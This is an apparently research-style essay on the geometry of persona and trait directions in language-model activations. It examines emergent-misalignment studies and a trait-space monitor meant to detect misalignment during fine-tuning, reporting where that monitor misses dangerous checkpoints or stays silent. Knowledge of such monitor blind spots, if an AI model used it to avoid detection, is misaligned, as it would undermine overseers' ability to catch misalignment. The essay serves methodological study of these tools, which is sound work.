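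This means the raw cosines are no longer evidence for a common trait or against opposed directions. It doesn't prove that the model lacks opposed directions, because there was only one fine-tuned model per trait, and neutral prompts may not bring out much of what each model learned.

The shared axis probably reflects the effects of fine-tuning in general. In later experiments on three other models, Hunter and colleagues trained copies on datasets that targeted no trait. The copies' behaviour still changed, and the changes correlated at 0.46 with the average side effects of training on specific traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, those average side effects correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and its base version, as though fine-tuning had partly undone the training that made the base model an assistant. Undoing that training can't explain the shared axis in the appendix, because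 those 24 models started from a base model. They may instead have picked up the format and style common to their training examples. In another experiment, a Llama model trained on ordinary replies from Qwen3-8B moved towards Qwen's traits, with a correlation of 0.90.

A model trained on neutral data would be a better reference than the original model, because subtracting it removes the general effects of fine-tuning. But if we subtract the same neutral model from every trait model, its own quirks enter every direction. If neutral models vary around the centre as much as trait models do, unrelated traits again have an expected cosine of 0.5. Averaging three neutral models lowers this to 0.25, and using a separate one for each trait lowers it to zero.

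### An overlap 657 times larger than chance

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for something present in a model before this training that might explain the spread. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply under two system prompts, one describing the reply's writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and measured the difference in the model's activations. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), 12 pairs of prompts at 24 layers gave 288 differences. Nadaf kept the four directions that best accounted for them, which gave each domain a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

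To compare two of these subspaces, we take each axis of one, find the fraction of its squared length that lies inside the other, and average over the four axes. This overlap share is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages k/d, because a random unit vector has an expected squared component of 1/d along each of the k axes. Here k/d is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces had an average overlap share of 0.513 across domains, 657 times as large.

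However, almost any consistent contrast would produce subspaces that overlap more than random ones. Nadaf built subspaces in the same way from prompts that varied the writing style or the topic. Their overlap shares were 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, about 1,025 and 582 times the random value. The contrast between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine as in code, so style subspaces from different domains overlap even though style has nothing to do with recklessness.

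Nadaf therefore also asked how much of the persona structure lies inside the style structure. For each kind of contrast, an eight-dimensional core summarises the four domains. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097. Both values were below the limit of 0.30 Nadaf had set in advance, but far above the 0.0016 (8/5,120) expected by chance. So the persona core is mostly distinct from the style core but shares some of its structure.

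Nadaf lists what each statistic can't separate:

| Statistic | Result | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap share between domains | 0.513 | A shared structure, and a contrast that is naturally the same in every domain |
| Overlap with another core | 0.182 (style), 0.097 (topic) | Two distinct structures, and two distinct recipes for finding them |
| Share of each domain inside the persona core | 0.893 to 0.937 | A domain that contributes to the core, and one that duplicates another domain |
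| Relabelling p-value | 0.0149 (style), 0.0089 (topic) | Anything finer than about 1 in 70 |

The p-values come from pooling the four persona subspaces with the four for style or topic and relabelling them. Eight subspaces can split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p is 1/71, or 0.014, after the usual step of adding one to both counts. The 0.0089 is below this limit because Nadaf estimated it from random relabellings, and it shouldn't count as stronger evidence than 0.0149. The smallest possible p may be even higher, at 2/70, or 0.029. Swapping the labels doesn't change the overlap between the two cores, so an exact count over the 70 splits would always include both the true split and its mirror image.

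Nadaf's k/d baseline is also too low for the share of each domain inside the core, because the core is built from those same domains. Four random subspaces at right angles to each other would span 16 dimensions, and an eight-dimensional core built from them would capture half of each on average. The observed shares of 0.893 to 0.937 are well above 0.5, but they aren't a thousand times larger than chance.

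Nadaf uses a more realistic baseline for three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After Nadaf removed the component common to all three, an index of agreement between their activation shifts was still 0.90. Models with matched random weight changes scored 0.11 after the same processing, compared with a theoretical chance level of 0.014. So the removal itself leaves some agreement, but far less than in the fine-tuned models. Because the random changes didn't come from training on text, this baseline can't show how much of the 0.90 comes from training on similar-looking advice. A comparison with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same format would show that.

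### What whitening left

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B models on the same three kinds of bad advice, plus insecure code. For each kind of training, they subtracted the average activation on aligned replies from the average on misaligned ones.

Whitening reduced the similarity between these directions. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the cosine between a direction from the base model and one from the chat model fell from 0.80 to 0.31. Of the six pairs of directions, code and medical advice were the most similar after whitening, at 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. All six were still above a control that used an unrelated sentiment direction.

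To judge whether 0.27 is large, we need to know how similar the directions from repeated training runs are. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the insecure-code training with different random seeds, and the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The overlap between the code and medical-advice directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the code run. This variation between training runs was much larger than the error from the limited number of replies. Confidence intervals based on replies alone would therefore have been far too narrow, and the order of the weakest pairs means little.

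The code direction came from a different fine-tuning method than the other three. If the method were causing the overlap, the other three should have been most similar to one another, but the most similar pair was the code direction and one of those three. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misaligned personas share a modest component, and that each also has a large component of its own.

Nadaf's index of agreement is 0.90 and one of Drake and Eberstadt's whitened cosines is 0.04, on nearly the same training data. The two studies used different model sizes and training methods, and Nadaf measured each model's whole shift while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned with aligned replies. The numbers don't contradict each other, but neither directly measures how much the misaligned models have in common.

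### When cosine misses a difference

Anisotropy can also hide a real difference. If two personas have activations of (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), the cosine similarity between the activations is 0.995, even though the personas can be perfectly distinguished by the second coordinate.

Sun and colleagues found something similar in real conversations. They wrote 30 personas, varying in formality, expertise, emotion and subject, and had three chat models play each one over 15 turns. They then tried to identify the persona from the activation just before each reply. One method found the ten most similar activations by cosine and used their personas as votes. The other was a linear probe. These are their AUROCs, averaged over the 30 personas:

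| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours in 10 dimensions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours in the top 10 principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

In Qwen and Mistral, cosine similarity did little better than guessing. Restricting it to ten dimensions that the probe used removed much of the difference in performance between it and the probe, but restricting it to the ten dimensions with the most variance made it worse. The information about personas was therefore mostly in directions where the activations vary relatively little.

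Subtracting the average activation changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 of the top components didn't help either. Unlike whitening, those corrections leave the remaining dimensions with unequal variances. The gap also depends on the task. For sentiment in single sentences, the dimensions selected using a probe gave cosine little or no advantage in any of the three models.

These results show that a low cosine isn't evidence that a model fails to distinguish personas. But the probe could have recognised the persona prompts rather than the personas themselves, because the training and test sets used the same prompts.

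### Should we remove a shared component?

Suppose the first number in a model's activations has a standard deviation of 5 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. One trait shifts the activations by (5, 3, 0) and another by (5, 0, 3). The cosine between these shifts is 25/34, or 0.74. Whitening divides the first number by 5, leaving (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.10.

If the first number tracks the length of the reply, whitening has corrected a bias. If it tracks harmfulness and both traits are harmful, whitening has hidden most of what they have in common. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall in the cosine which has happened. Drake and Eberstadt attribute much of the overlap between the financial and sports directions to uneven variance, but whitening would also have shrunk an overlap that came from a real common trait along a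 high-variance direction.

It helps to estimate the shared component from data that shouldn't contain the traits, such as neutral prompts of the same length and format, or models fine-tuned on neutral text. If removing that component eliminates the similarity, the similarity probably came from the training or the prompts. If we estimate the component from the trait directions, it includes everything they have in common. For evil, deception and cruelty, the average direction may represent harmfulness, and removing it would make three related traits look unrelated or even opposed.

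Training on neutral data can also change a model's traits. After Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on datasets that targeted no trait, its score for caring about the user fell by 0.34 on their standardised scale. Training on other traits lowered that score by 0.99 on average. Subtracting the neutral model's shift would therefore remove a real loss of caring from every trait's direction, including that of spitefulness, where the loss may be part of the trait.

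## Can a chosen set of trait axes create a dominant axis?

Researchers also use trait directions together as a set of axes. They score a model on several traits before and after training, then look for a pattern in the changes. If the axes overlap, even random changes will have a pattern, which can look like a single dominant axis with an obvious meaning.

### How overlapping axes make a pattern out of noise

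In this made-up example, activations have two numbers. We score changes in them on an honesty axis, (1, 0), and a helpfulness axis, (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. Four training runs change the activations by (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the changes have equal variance in every direction. Their scores on the two axes are (1, 0.6), (−1, −0.6), (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8). The scores on each axis have a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between the axes is 0.3. The first PCA component therefore weights honesty and helpfulness equally and explains 80% of the variance. This pattern comes entirely from the angle between the axes, so it isn't evidence that training raises or lowers the two traits together.

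The same thing happens with any number of axes. Let the columns of a matrix D be the axes, each of length 1, so that a change Δ in the activations has scores DᵀΔ. If the changes spread equally in all directions, with variance σ² in each, the covariance of the scores is

Dᵀ(σ²I)D = σ²DᵀD = σ²G

G is the Gram matrix, which contains the cosine between every pair of axes and has ones on its diagonal. The principal components of the scores are then the eigenvectors of G, which depends only on the axes.

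Suppose we project noise with equal variance in every direction onto seven trait axes, and every pair of axes has a cosine of 0.3. The first component has equal weights on all seven axes and a variance proportional to 1 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.8. The other six components have 0.7 each, so the total is 7 and the first component takes 40% of the variance, compared with 14% for perpendicular axes. If some traits are opposites, such as honesty and sycophancy, we can reverse the signs of one group before doing the calculation. The share is still 40%, but in the original signs the component has positive weights on the good traits and negative weights on the bad ones, so noise can produce an axis that looks like alignment.

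Having few runs further raises the first component's share of the variance. With only 12 random changes, that share is roughly a third even if the seven axes are perpendicular, because the first component is by definition the direction that happened to vary most.

PCA on the trait directions gives almost the same information as G, because DDᵀ and DᵀD have the same non-zero eigenvalues. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) computes directions for 385 pairs of opposing traits. The first component accounts for 37% of their variance, and its highest-loading traits concern intellectual refinement and competence. Random changes scored on those 385 axes would also have a first component with about 37% of the variance, apart from the effect of any average that PCA may subtract. We would name that component after intellect even though the changes were random.

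### Removing the overlap

Multiplying the scores by G^(−1/2) removes the effect. The covariance becomes G^(−1/2)(σ²G)G^(−1/2) = σ²I, so no component stands out except by chance. In the two-axis example, the scores become ±(0.95, 0.32) and ±(−0.32, 0.95). They are uncorrelated, and each component accounts for 50% of the variance.

This is whitening again, but with the Gram matrix instead of the covariance of the activations. Whitening with the covariance of the observed scores would be a mistake, because it would give every component equal variance and erase any real pattern too.

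Other matrices also remove the overlap, since whitened scores stay uncorrelated under any rotation. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) shows that the inverse square root keeps the new variables as close as possible to the originals. Rotation changes each component's weights on the individual variables but not how much variance it explains. So whitening can test whether a dominant axis exists, but the name we give that axis depends partly on which whitening matrix we choose.

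### Seven traits and 48 training runs

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses trait axes to look for emergent misalignment while a model is being trained. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means direction from activations at the last token before the reply, using 30 questions under ten opposing system prompts.

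Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, with three random seeds each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. To measure a model's drift, they gave it 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, scored the average on the original model's seven axes and subtracted the original model's scores. They divided the result by the length of the original model's average activation, because activations were about 80 times larger in some models than in others.

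This gave 48 drift vectors of seven numbers each, and the first component accounted for 78.6% of their variance. Some of that share had to come from overlap between the axes, because every trait direction overlapped with others. On average, honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility had positive cosines with each other and negative cosines with the other three traits. The average cosines that Nghiem and colleagues report imply that even if drift were spread evenly across directions, the first component would account for at least 31% of the variance in Qwen and at least 50% in Gemma.

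Nghiem and colleagues ran three controls. They whitened the scores with the Gram matrix, simulated random drift, and applied PCA to the raw activations without using the traits at all. For the simulation, they replaced each run's drift with a random direction of the same length, scored it on the real axes and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the first component's share of the variance, with the 95th percentile for random drift:

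| Model | Trait scores | After whitening | Random drift, trait scores | Raw activations | Random drift, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 24.2% |
| All four | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | | |

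With these axes, a first component that explained half of the variance would have been unremarkable. The observed shares are 16.5 to 27.9 percentage points higher than those for random drift, so the overlap between the axes doesn't explain all of the pattern. Whitening made little difference in three of the models, but it lowered the share for all four together from 78.6% to 56.9%. This figure isn't comparable with the 54.5% for random drift, which comes from scores without whitening. Whitening the random drift too would lower its share.

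### Is random drift the right comparison?

The simulation is also too easy to beat because it gives each of a model's 12 runs its own random direction, even though those runs are three repeats on each of four datasets. Repeats on the same data probably move a model in nearly the same direction. When Nghiem and colleagues later fine-tuned all the weights, the directions from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.973.

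Suppose repeat runs are identical and the four datasets move the activations equally far in perpendicular directions. The datasets share no axis, but after PCA subtracts the average, three components each explain a third of the variance. Mistral's 36.9% in the raw activations is hardly more than that. If one dataset moves the model much further than the others, the first component can explain most of the variance without any agreement between datasets. The 96.9% to 99.5% of raw drift explained by the first five components is also less impressive, since about three components are enough for four groups of near-identical runs. A better simulation would draw one random direction per dataset and use it for all three seeds.

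The consistency between datasets is better evidence. Overlap between the axes can make unrelated drifts fall along the same line, but they would be as likely to go one way along it as the other. In Llama and Gemma, the drift from nearly every dataset pointed the same way along the first component, with a cosine of about 0.98. This held for the four original datasets and for three more that weren't used to find the component, except for one Gemma run type that barely moved.

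Nghiem and colleagues also used only the final checkpoint of each run, the copy saved at the end of training, in this analysis. This avoids another source of dominant axes, because PCA on successive checkpoints from a single run could find one even if training had moved the model at random. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the first few components of a long random walk in many dimensions contain most of its variance. In the limit, the first component alone contains 6/π², or about 61%.

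### Would other data or prompts give the same axis?

Nghiem and colleagues left out each dataset in turn and recomputed the first component from the other 36 drift vectors. Its cosine with the original was always at least 0.989, and its share of the variance stayed between 77.2% and 82.7%. Adding the three extra datasets gave a cosine of 0.992.

They then changed the prompts that defined the axes. In each of 20 repetitions, they kept three randomly chosen prompts out of the five on each side of every trait. The new trait directions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals, though one power-seeking direction fell to 0.68. The first component was more stable, with an average cosine of 0.97 and a minimum of 0.91. When another model paraphrased all 70 prompts, the trait directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, and the first component had a cosine of 0.96.

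These tests show that the component doesn't depend on one dataset or a few phrases, but they can't rule out that it depends on the choice of traits, because every version uses the same seven traits. If overlap between the axes had produced the whole pattern, paraphrases that preserved the overlap would have preserved the pattern too.

### Where the name comes from

The component has weights of 0.60 on harmlessness, 0.52 on helpfulness, 0.30 on honesty and 0.21 on corrigibility. Its weights are about −0.31 on both power-seeking and confidence and −0.21 on sycophancy. Training moved the models towards the negative end, so Nghiem and colleagues describe the drift as mainly a drop in harmlessness and helpfulness and a rise in power-seeking.

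Noise would have produced almost the same description. If the drift were spread evenly and the axes overlapped equally, each of the four good traits would have a weight of 0.38 and each of the other three −0.38. The cosine between that pattern and the observed one is 0.93. We can therefore learn little about the drift from the signs of the weights. The differences in size are more informative, such as the weight on harmlessness being three times the weight on corrigibility.

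Overlapping axes can also count the same movement more than once. Suppose training moves a model by 1 in the direction opposite to harmlessness, and the harmlessness and power-seeking axes have a cosine of −0.4. The model's power-seeking score rises by 0.4, although training has changed only one thing. We would report a loss of harmlessness, and whether we also reported a rise in power-seeking would depend only on whether that trait was on our list.

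Replication in other models doesn't solve this, because their axes overlap in similar ways. Each model has its own activation space, and only the trait names link scores across models. A component can therefore look the same in four models because each analysis used the same seven trait names. Hunter and colleagues were more cautious in interpreting three factors from behavioural tests of 19 traits. The factors replicated across three models, with similarities of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the 95th percentile of random data. They still treated each label as a description of the highest-loading traits, not as a construct that those traits share.

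### Benign training along the same axis

In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and the two differed mainly in how far they moved it. This suggests that the first component doesn't represent misalignment, because harmless training shouldn't move a model far along a misalignment axis. In Mistral and Qwen, however, the harmless datasets caused smaller drifts that were less closely aligned with the component.

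To make a fairer comparison, Nghiem and colleagues took prompts about extreme sports that came with reckless replies, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious reply to each one. They fine-tuned each of the four models on 1,000 of the reckless replies and, separately, on the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds. Afterwards, they measured how often the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

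| Model | Misaligned answers after reckless replies | After safe replies | Safe drift as a share of reckless drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | 31% |

Both kinds of training moved the models along the first component. In Llama, training on sensible advice about sport produced almost three-quarters as much drift as training on reckless advice, but didn't make the model misaligned. The drift is therefore probably due more to something both kinds of training share, such as the subject, the first-person narrative style or fine-tuning in general, than to a loss of harmlessness.

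Distance along the component doesn't reliably indicate misalignment either. Two kinds of training left Llama at almost the same point, but 4.0% of its answers were misaligned after one and 29.2% after the other. In longer runs on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of general instructions, an alarm based only on distance went off at about 69% of checkpoints, even though the models never became misaligned.

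Nadaf found a similar problem at the start of training. He measured misalignment as the difference between a model's probabilities for misaligned and aligned answers, then compared the first training step with the direction in weight space that raises this difference fastest. The cosine was 0.0233 for ordinary chat, 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0000029 for a random direction. Insecure code seems strongly linked to misalignment when compared only with the random direction, but harmless chat has a slightly higher cosine.

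Studies of misaligned behaviour also need a benign baseline. Gupta and colleagues note that training on harmless but unpopular tastes produced misaligned answers at a rate comparable to the 4.01% that earlier researchers found after training on explicitly misaligned code.

Fine-tuning moved these models mainly along a few directions, and datasets with little in common often moved them the same way. That is a finding about the models, though the simulation makes it look more surprising than it is. But the description of the main direction as less harmless and more power-seeking comes largely from the choice of axes. If Nghiem and colleagues had scored the same drift on formality, humour and warmth, they would have had to describe it in those terms.

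### Does better prediction justify the name?

One reply is that the seven traits must be the right ones because they predict misalignment better than other axes do. Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a checkpoint's rate of misaligned answers from its seven drift scores. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were actually misaligned, and tested the forest on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets.

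With the alignment traits, the forest missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (4 out of 217). It missed 36.9% with seven other concepts (verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity) and an average of 43.9% over ten draws of seven random perpendicular axes. With the first component alone, the miss rate was 18.9%, so the smaller differences between traits contain much of the useful information. On the matched sports data, the forest missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

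This is good evidence that the alignment axes pick up something about misalignment that arbitrary axes don't. But it doesn't show that each axis measures the trait in its name. A forest that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the one that used all seven traits. A forest with only honesty and corrigibility had the same miss rate as the full one, and a forest with honesty alone missed 2.8%. Yet when Nghiem and colleagues removed one trait at a time, honesty was the most important trait in Mistral but ranked sixth of seven in Llama and Qwen.

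The best set of three traits also differed between those models, and no trait appeared in all three sets. A forest that used only harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama, even though those traits have some of the largest weights in the first component. If the axes measured the traits they are named after, we would expect the same traits to be useful in different models. It seems more likely that several overlapping axes pick up the same change, and that the best one for this varies from model to model.

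The prediction also depends on earlier training runs with known outcomes. A forest trained on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 14B but none in Phi-4, a model of the same size. When training started from a model that was already misaligned, the original monitor never raised an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues recommend treating the traits as a joint coordinate system rather than as separate probes for the behaviours they are named after.

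### When every persona moves together

A shared shift can also dominate comparisons between whole sets of personas. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector to the activations on every prompt, it moves the vectors for the teacher, the ghost and the assistant in the same direction. Running PCA on those changes without subtracting their average would give one dominant direction, even if the training had nothing to do with personas.

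*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning often adds such a vector. It compares the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference contained information about the training data, and adding more of it to the activations made the models write text resembling that data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice brought up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista. A vector like this can have a nonzero score on every trait axis, because a vector scores zero only on axes at right angles to it.

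Informal tests on published emergent-misalignment models found the same pattern in persona vectors. A single average shift accounted for most of the change in 48 to 200 personas, depending on the model family, and no persona moved in the opposite direction. If the personas had shifted independently at random, the average shift would have accounted for about 1% of the change. The same shift also appeared in a fine-tuned control that stayed aligned, so it doesn't show that training corrupted every character.

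In the misaligned models, the assistant persona also tended to move further from the assistant end of the original model's Assistant Axis than the other personas did, and the larger this difference, the more misaligned the model was. However, each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and only the Qwen family had enough to reach significance. With three models, the smallest possible one-sided permutation p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

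Changing the training data would test the shared shift more directly. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the constant vector, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Researchers could train models on bad advice with and without the unrelated text, then compare only the pairs that became equally misaligned. If the dominant axis disappeared in the models trained with the unrelated text, it wasn't necessary for the misalignment, whatever traits it seemed to combine.

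## If many directions work, which one is the model's?

Naming a direction after a trait is even harder when several directions track the trait. The three methods in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, for example, separated the same classes along very different directions. Some disagreement is expected, because a difference of means describes how activations change when the label changes, while a trained probe's weights describe how best to predict the label from the activations.

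### Weights and patterns

In this made-up example, each activation consists of two numbers. Empathetic replies average 1 higher than cold ones on the first number and the same on the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9.

If both classes have the same covariance matrix S, the best linear weights are S⁻¹ times the difference of means. Here S has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 in the other two cells, so the weights are about (5.3, −4.7). The second number gets nearly as much weight as the first, even though its mean is the same in both classes. The noise in the two numbers is correlated, so when the second is high, the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to empathy. Subtracting the second corrects for this. With normally distributed noise, the correction raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

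If we read the weights as a description of the model, we would wrongly conclude that empathy lowers the second number. Multiplying the weights by S gives (1, 0) again, called the activation pattern. We can also get this pattern from the covariance between each number in the activation and the probe's output. Haufe and colleagues set out the distinction between weights and patterns for brain imaging in 2014. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* credits them with showing that any linear classifier, which works backwards from data to label, has an equivalent forward model of how the data arise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses two brain measurements to illustrate how weights can mislead. One equals a behaviour minus some noise, and the other equals the noise.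 Adding them with equal weights predicts the behaviour perfectly, although the second measurement is unrelated to it.

Weights and patterns can differ much more than this. If the second number has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the best weights are about (5.3, −47), and their cosine with the difference of means falls from 0.74 to 0.11. The AUROC is still 0.95. A probe and a difference of means can therefore be almost perpendicular even when both are computed from the same data for the same property.

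The pattern isn't always the better description, because it includes everything that changes with the label. If empathetic replies are longer, the pattern includes length. Later layers may also process the activations using weights that match neither direction.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

Shrinking the second number changed the cosine without adding or removing any information. Other invertible changes of coordinates can do the same. If we replace each activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, we can replace a probe's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw and get the same scores. A linear probe can still decode everything it could before, but the angles between directions can change.

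For example, suppose the pattern for kindness is (1, 0), the pattern for honesty is (0, 1), and each trait's probe weights equal its pattern. If we replace each activation (x, y) with (x + y, y), the patterns become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. The weights become (1, −1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of −0.71. Every reply keeps the same kindness and honesty scores, but the traits, which looked unrelated before, now look related if we compare patterns and opposed if we compare weights.

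We therefore have to choose a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, before we can say that two directions are similar. The ordinary dot product is one choice, and whitening amounts to another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a third, the causal inner product. It is meant to put two concepts at right angles if either can change without the other, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to. The product of two directions u and v is uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix, over the vocabulary, of the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token.

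This formula assumes that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values on two freely varying concepts are independent. That is easier to accept for language and gender than for character traits. Researchers often want to find out whether a model's kindness can vary separately from its honesty, so they can't assume the answer when choosing the metric. Persona vectors also usually come from the middle layers, while the metric comes from the vectors the model uses at its output.

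### Directions that detect and directions that steer

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared directions that detect a value with directions that steer a model towards it. They collected 1,255 questions about climate and had a language model label each one for four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. For each value, they trained a probe to detect whether a question involved it. They also built a contrast direction, much like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under a persona prompt that emphasised the value.

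The two kinds of direction were nearly perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute cosine between the probe and contrast directions for the same value was 0.025 to 0.037 at every layer from 8 to 28. Random directions average 0.012. Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer the model, and they describe the probe directions as causally inert.

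Their own steering results don't support the word "inert". They steered Llama-3.2-3B and asked a judge model whether the steered reply put more emphasis on the intended value than an unsteered reply did. The score was the share of wins minus the average share for the three other values. The probe directions scored 5.8 percentage points and the contrast directions 5.9. The contrast directions did better only after a correction for the overlap between them, which raised their score to 14.0.

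The low cosines may also have simpler causes. The probe separates questions about social justice from other questions, while the contrast direction separates two ways of answering the same questions, so the two may track different properties. The cosines could also be low partly because the probe's weights correct for noise, while the contrast direction is a pattern. We could test this by converting the weights into a pattern and comparing that with the contrast direction. If the cosine rose sharply, noise correction would explain much of the original difference. If it stayed near zero, the two directions would more likely track different properties.

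The correction also makes it harder to identify the model's own direction. In the smaller model, the contrast directions had cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 with each other. Pan and colleagues attribute this overlap to a general tendency to be opinionated, though subtracting a common neutral average would also make the directions overlap. To correct for this overlap, they multiplied the requested strengths by the inverse of the Gram matrix, so that steering towards one value doesn't move the activations along the other three directions. The cosines they report imply that the corrected social-justice direction, which steers more specifically, has a cosine of only about 0.46 with the original direction from the persona prompts. The corrected direction also depends on which values are included, because adding a fifth would change the correction for the first four.

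### Are steering vectors identifiable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its own multiples, gives the same outputs for every prompt and every steering strength. Their proof assumes that the network is smooth enough to approximate with straight lines, that the prompts are varied, and that steering can affect the output at all. It goes as follows:

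1. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens) is approximately Jv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the effect of each number in the activation on each logit.
2. Suppose that J has a null space, meaning that there are vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect.
4. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

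For instance, if the logits depend on only the first two of three numbers, steering by (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) gives the same outputs, although the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.20.

The algebra is correct, but it requires the Jacobian to have an exact null space, and a real model's may not. The Jacobian has tens of thousands of rows and a few thousand columns, so every direction could affect at least some logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the outputs to depend on far fewer dimensions, which suggests that many directions have small but not necessarily zero effects. The approximation in the first step also predicts the effects of practical steering poorly. Pan and colleagues estimate that a linear approximation of steering's effect on their value scores holds only when the added vector is under 1% of the activation's length, but useful steering took a vector of about 15% of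 that length.

In the later version of the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate from activations on 200 prompts that 94% of Llama's dimensions and 86% to 88% of Qwen's are inert. This doesn't settle the matter, because they measured the directions along which activations vary, and later layers may be sensitive to directions along which activations rarely move. They acknowledge that they haven't shown the two sets of directions to be the same. Also, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 199 dimensions, which is under 5% of Llama's 4,096.

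A second argument in the first version of the paper is that the model could be rewritten in other coordinates. Replacing activations h with Ah and adjusting the next layer to match would leave the outputs unchanged and turn v into Av. But Av in the rewritten model is the same intervention as v in the original. The rewriting shows that cosines depend on coordinates, but it doesn't give two different vectors with the same effect in one model.

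### Adding a perpendicular vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first version, they built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They then added a random perpendicular vector to each one. On 100 new prompts, the altered vectors steered the models about as well as the originals. The later version covers five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and adds tests on new topics and genres.

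But the altered vector still contains all of the original, so we would expect this result whenever a random direction has little effect on the trait. Suppose a model's formality depended only on the first number in its activations. Steering by (1, 0, 0) and by (1, 0.6, 0.8) would then make it equally formal, even though a single direction controlled formality completely. So the experiment can show that many vectors steer a trait, but it can't rule out that the model reads the trait from one particular direction.

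Adding the perpendicular vector also changed the outputs, moving the logits 85% to 105% as far as the original steering vector did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The perpendicular vectors are clearly not in the null space, so the pairs of vectors are equivalent only in their effect on the trait score.

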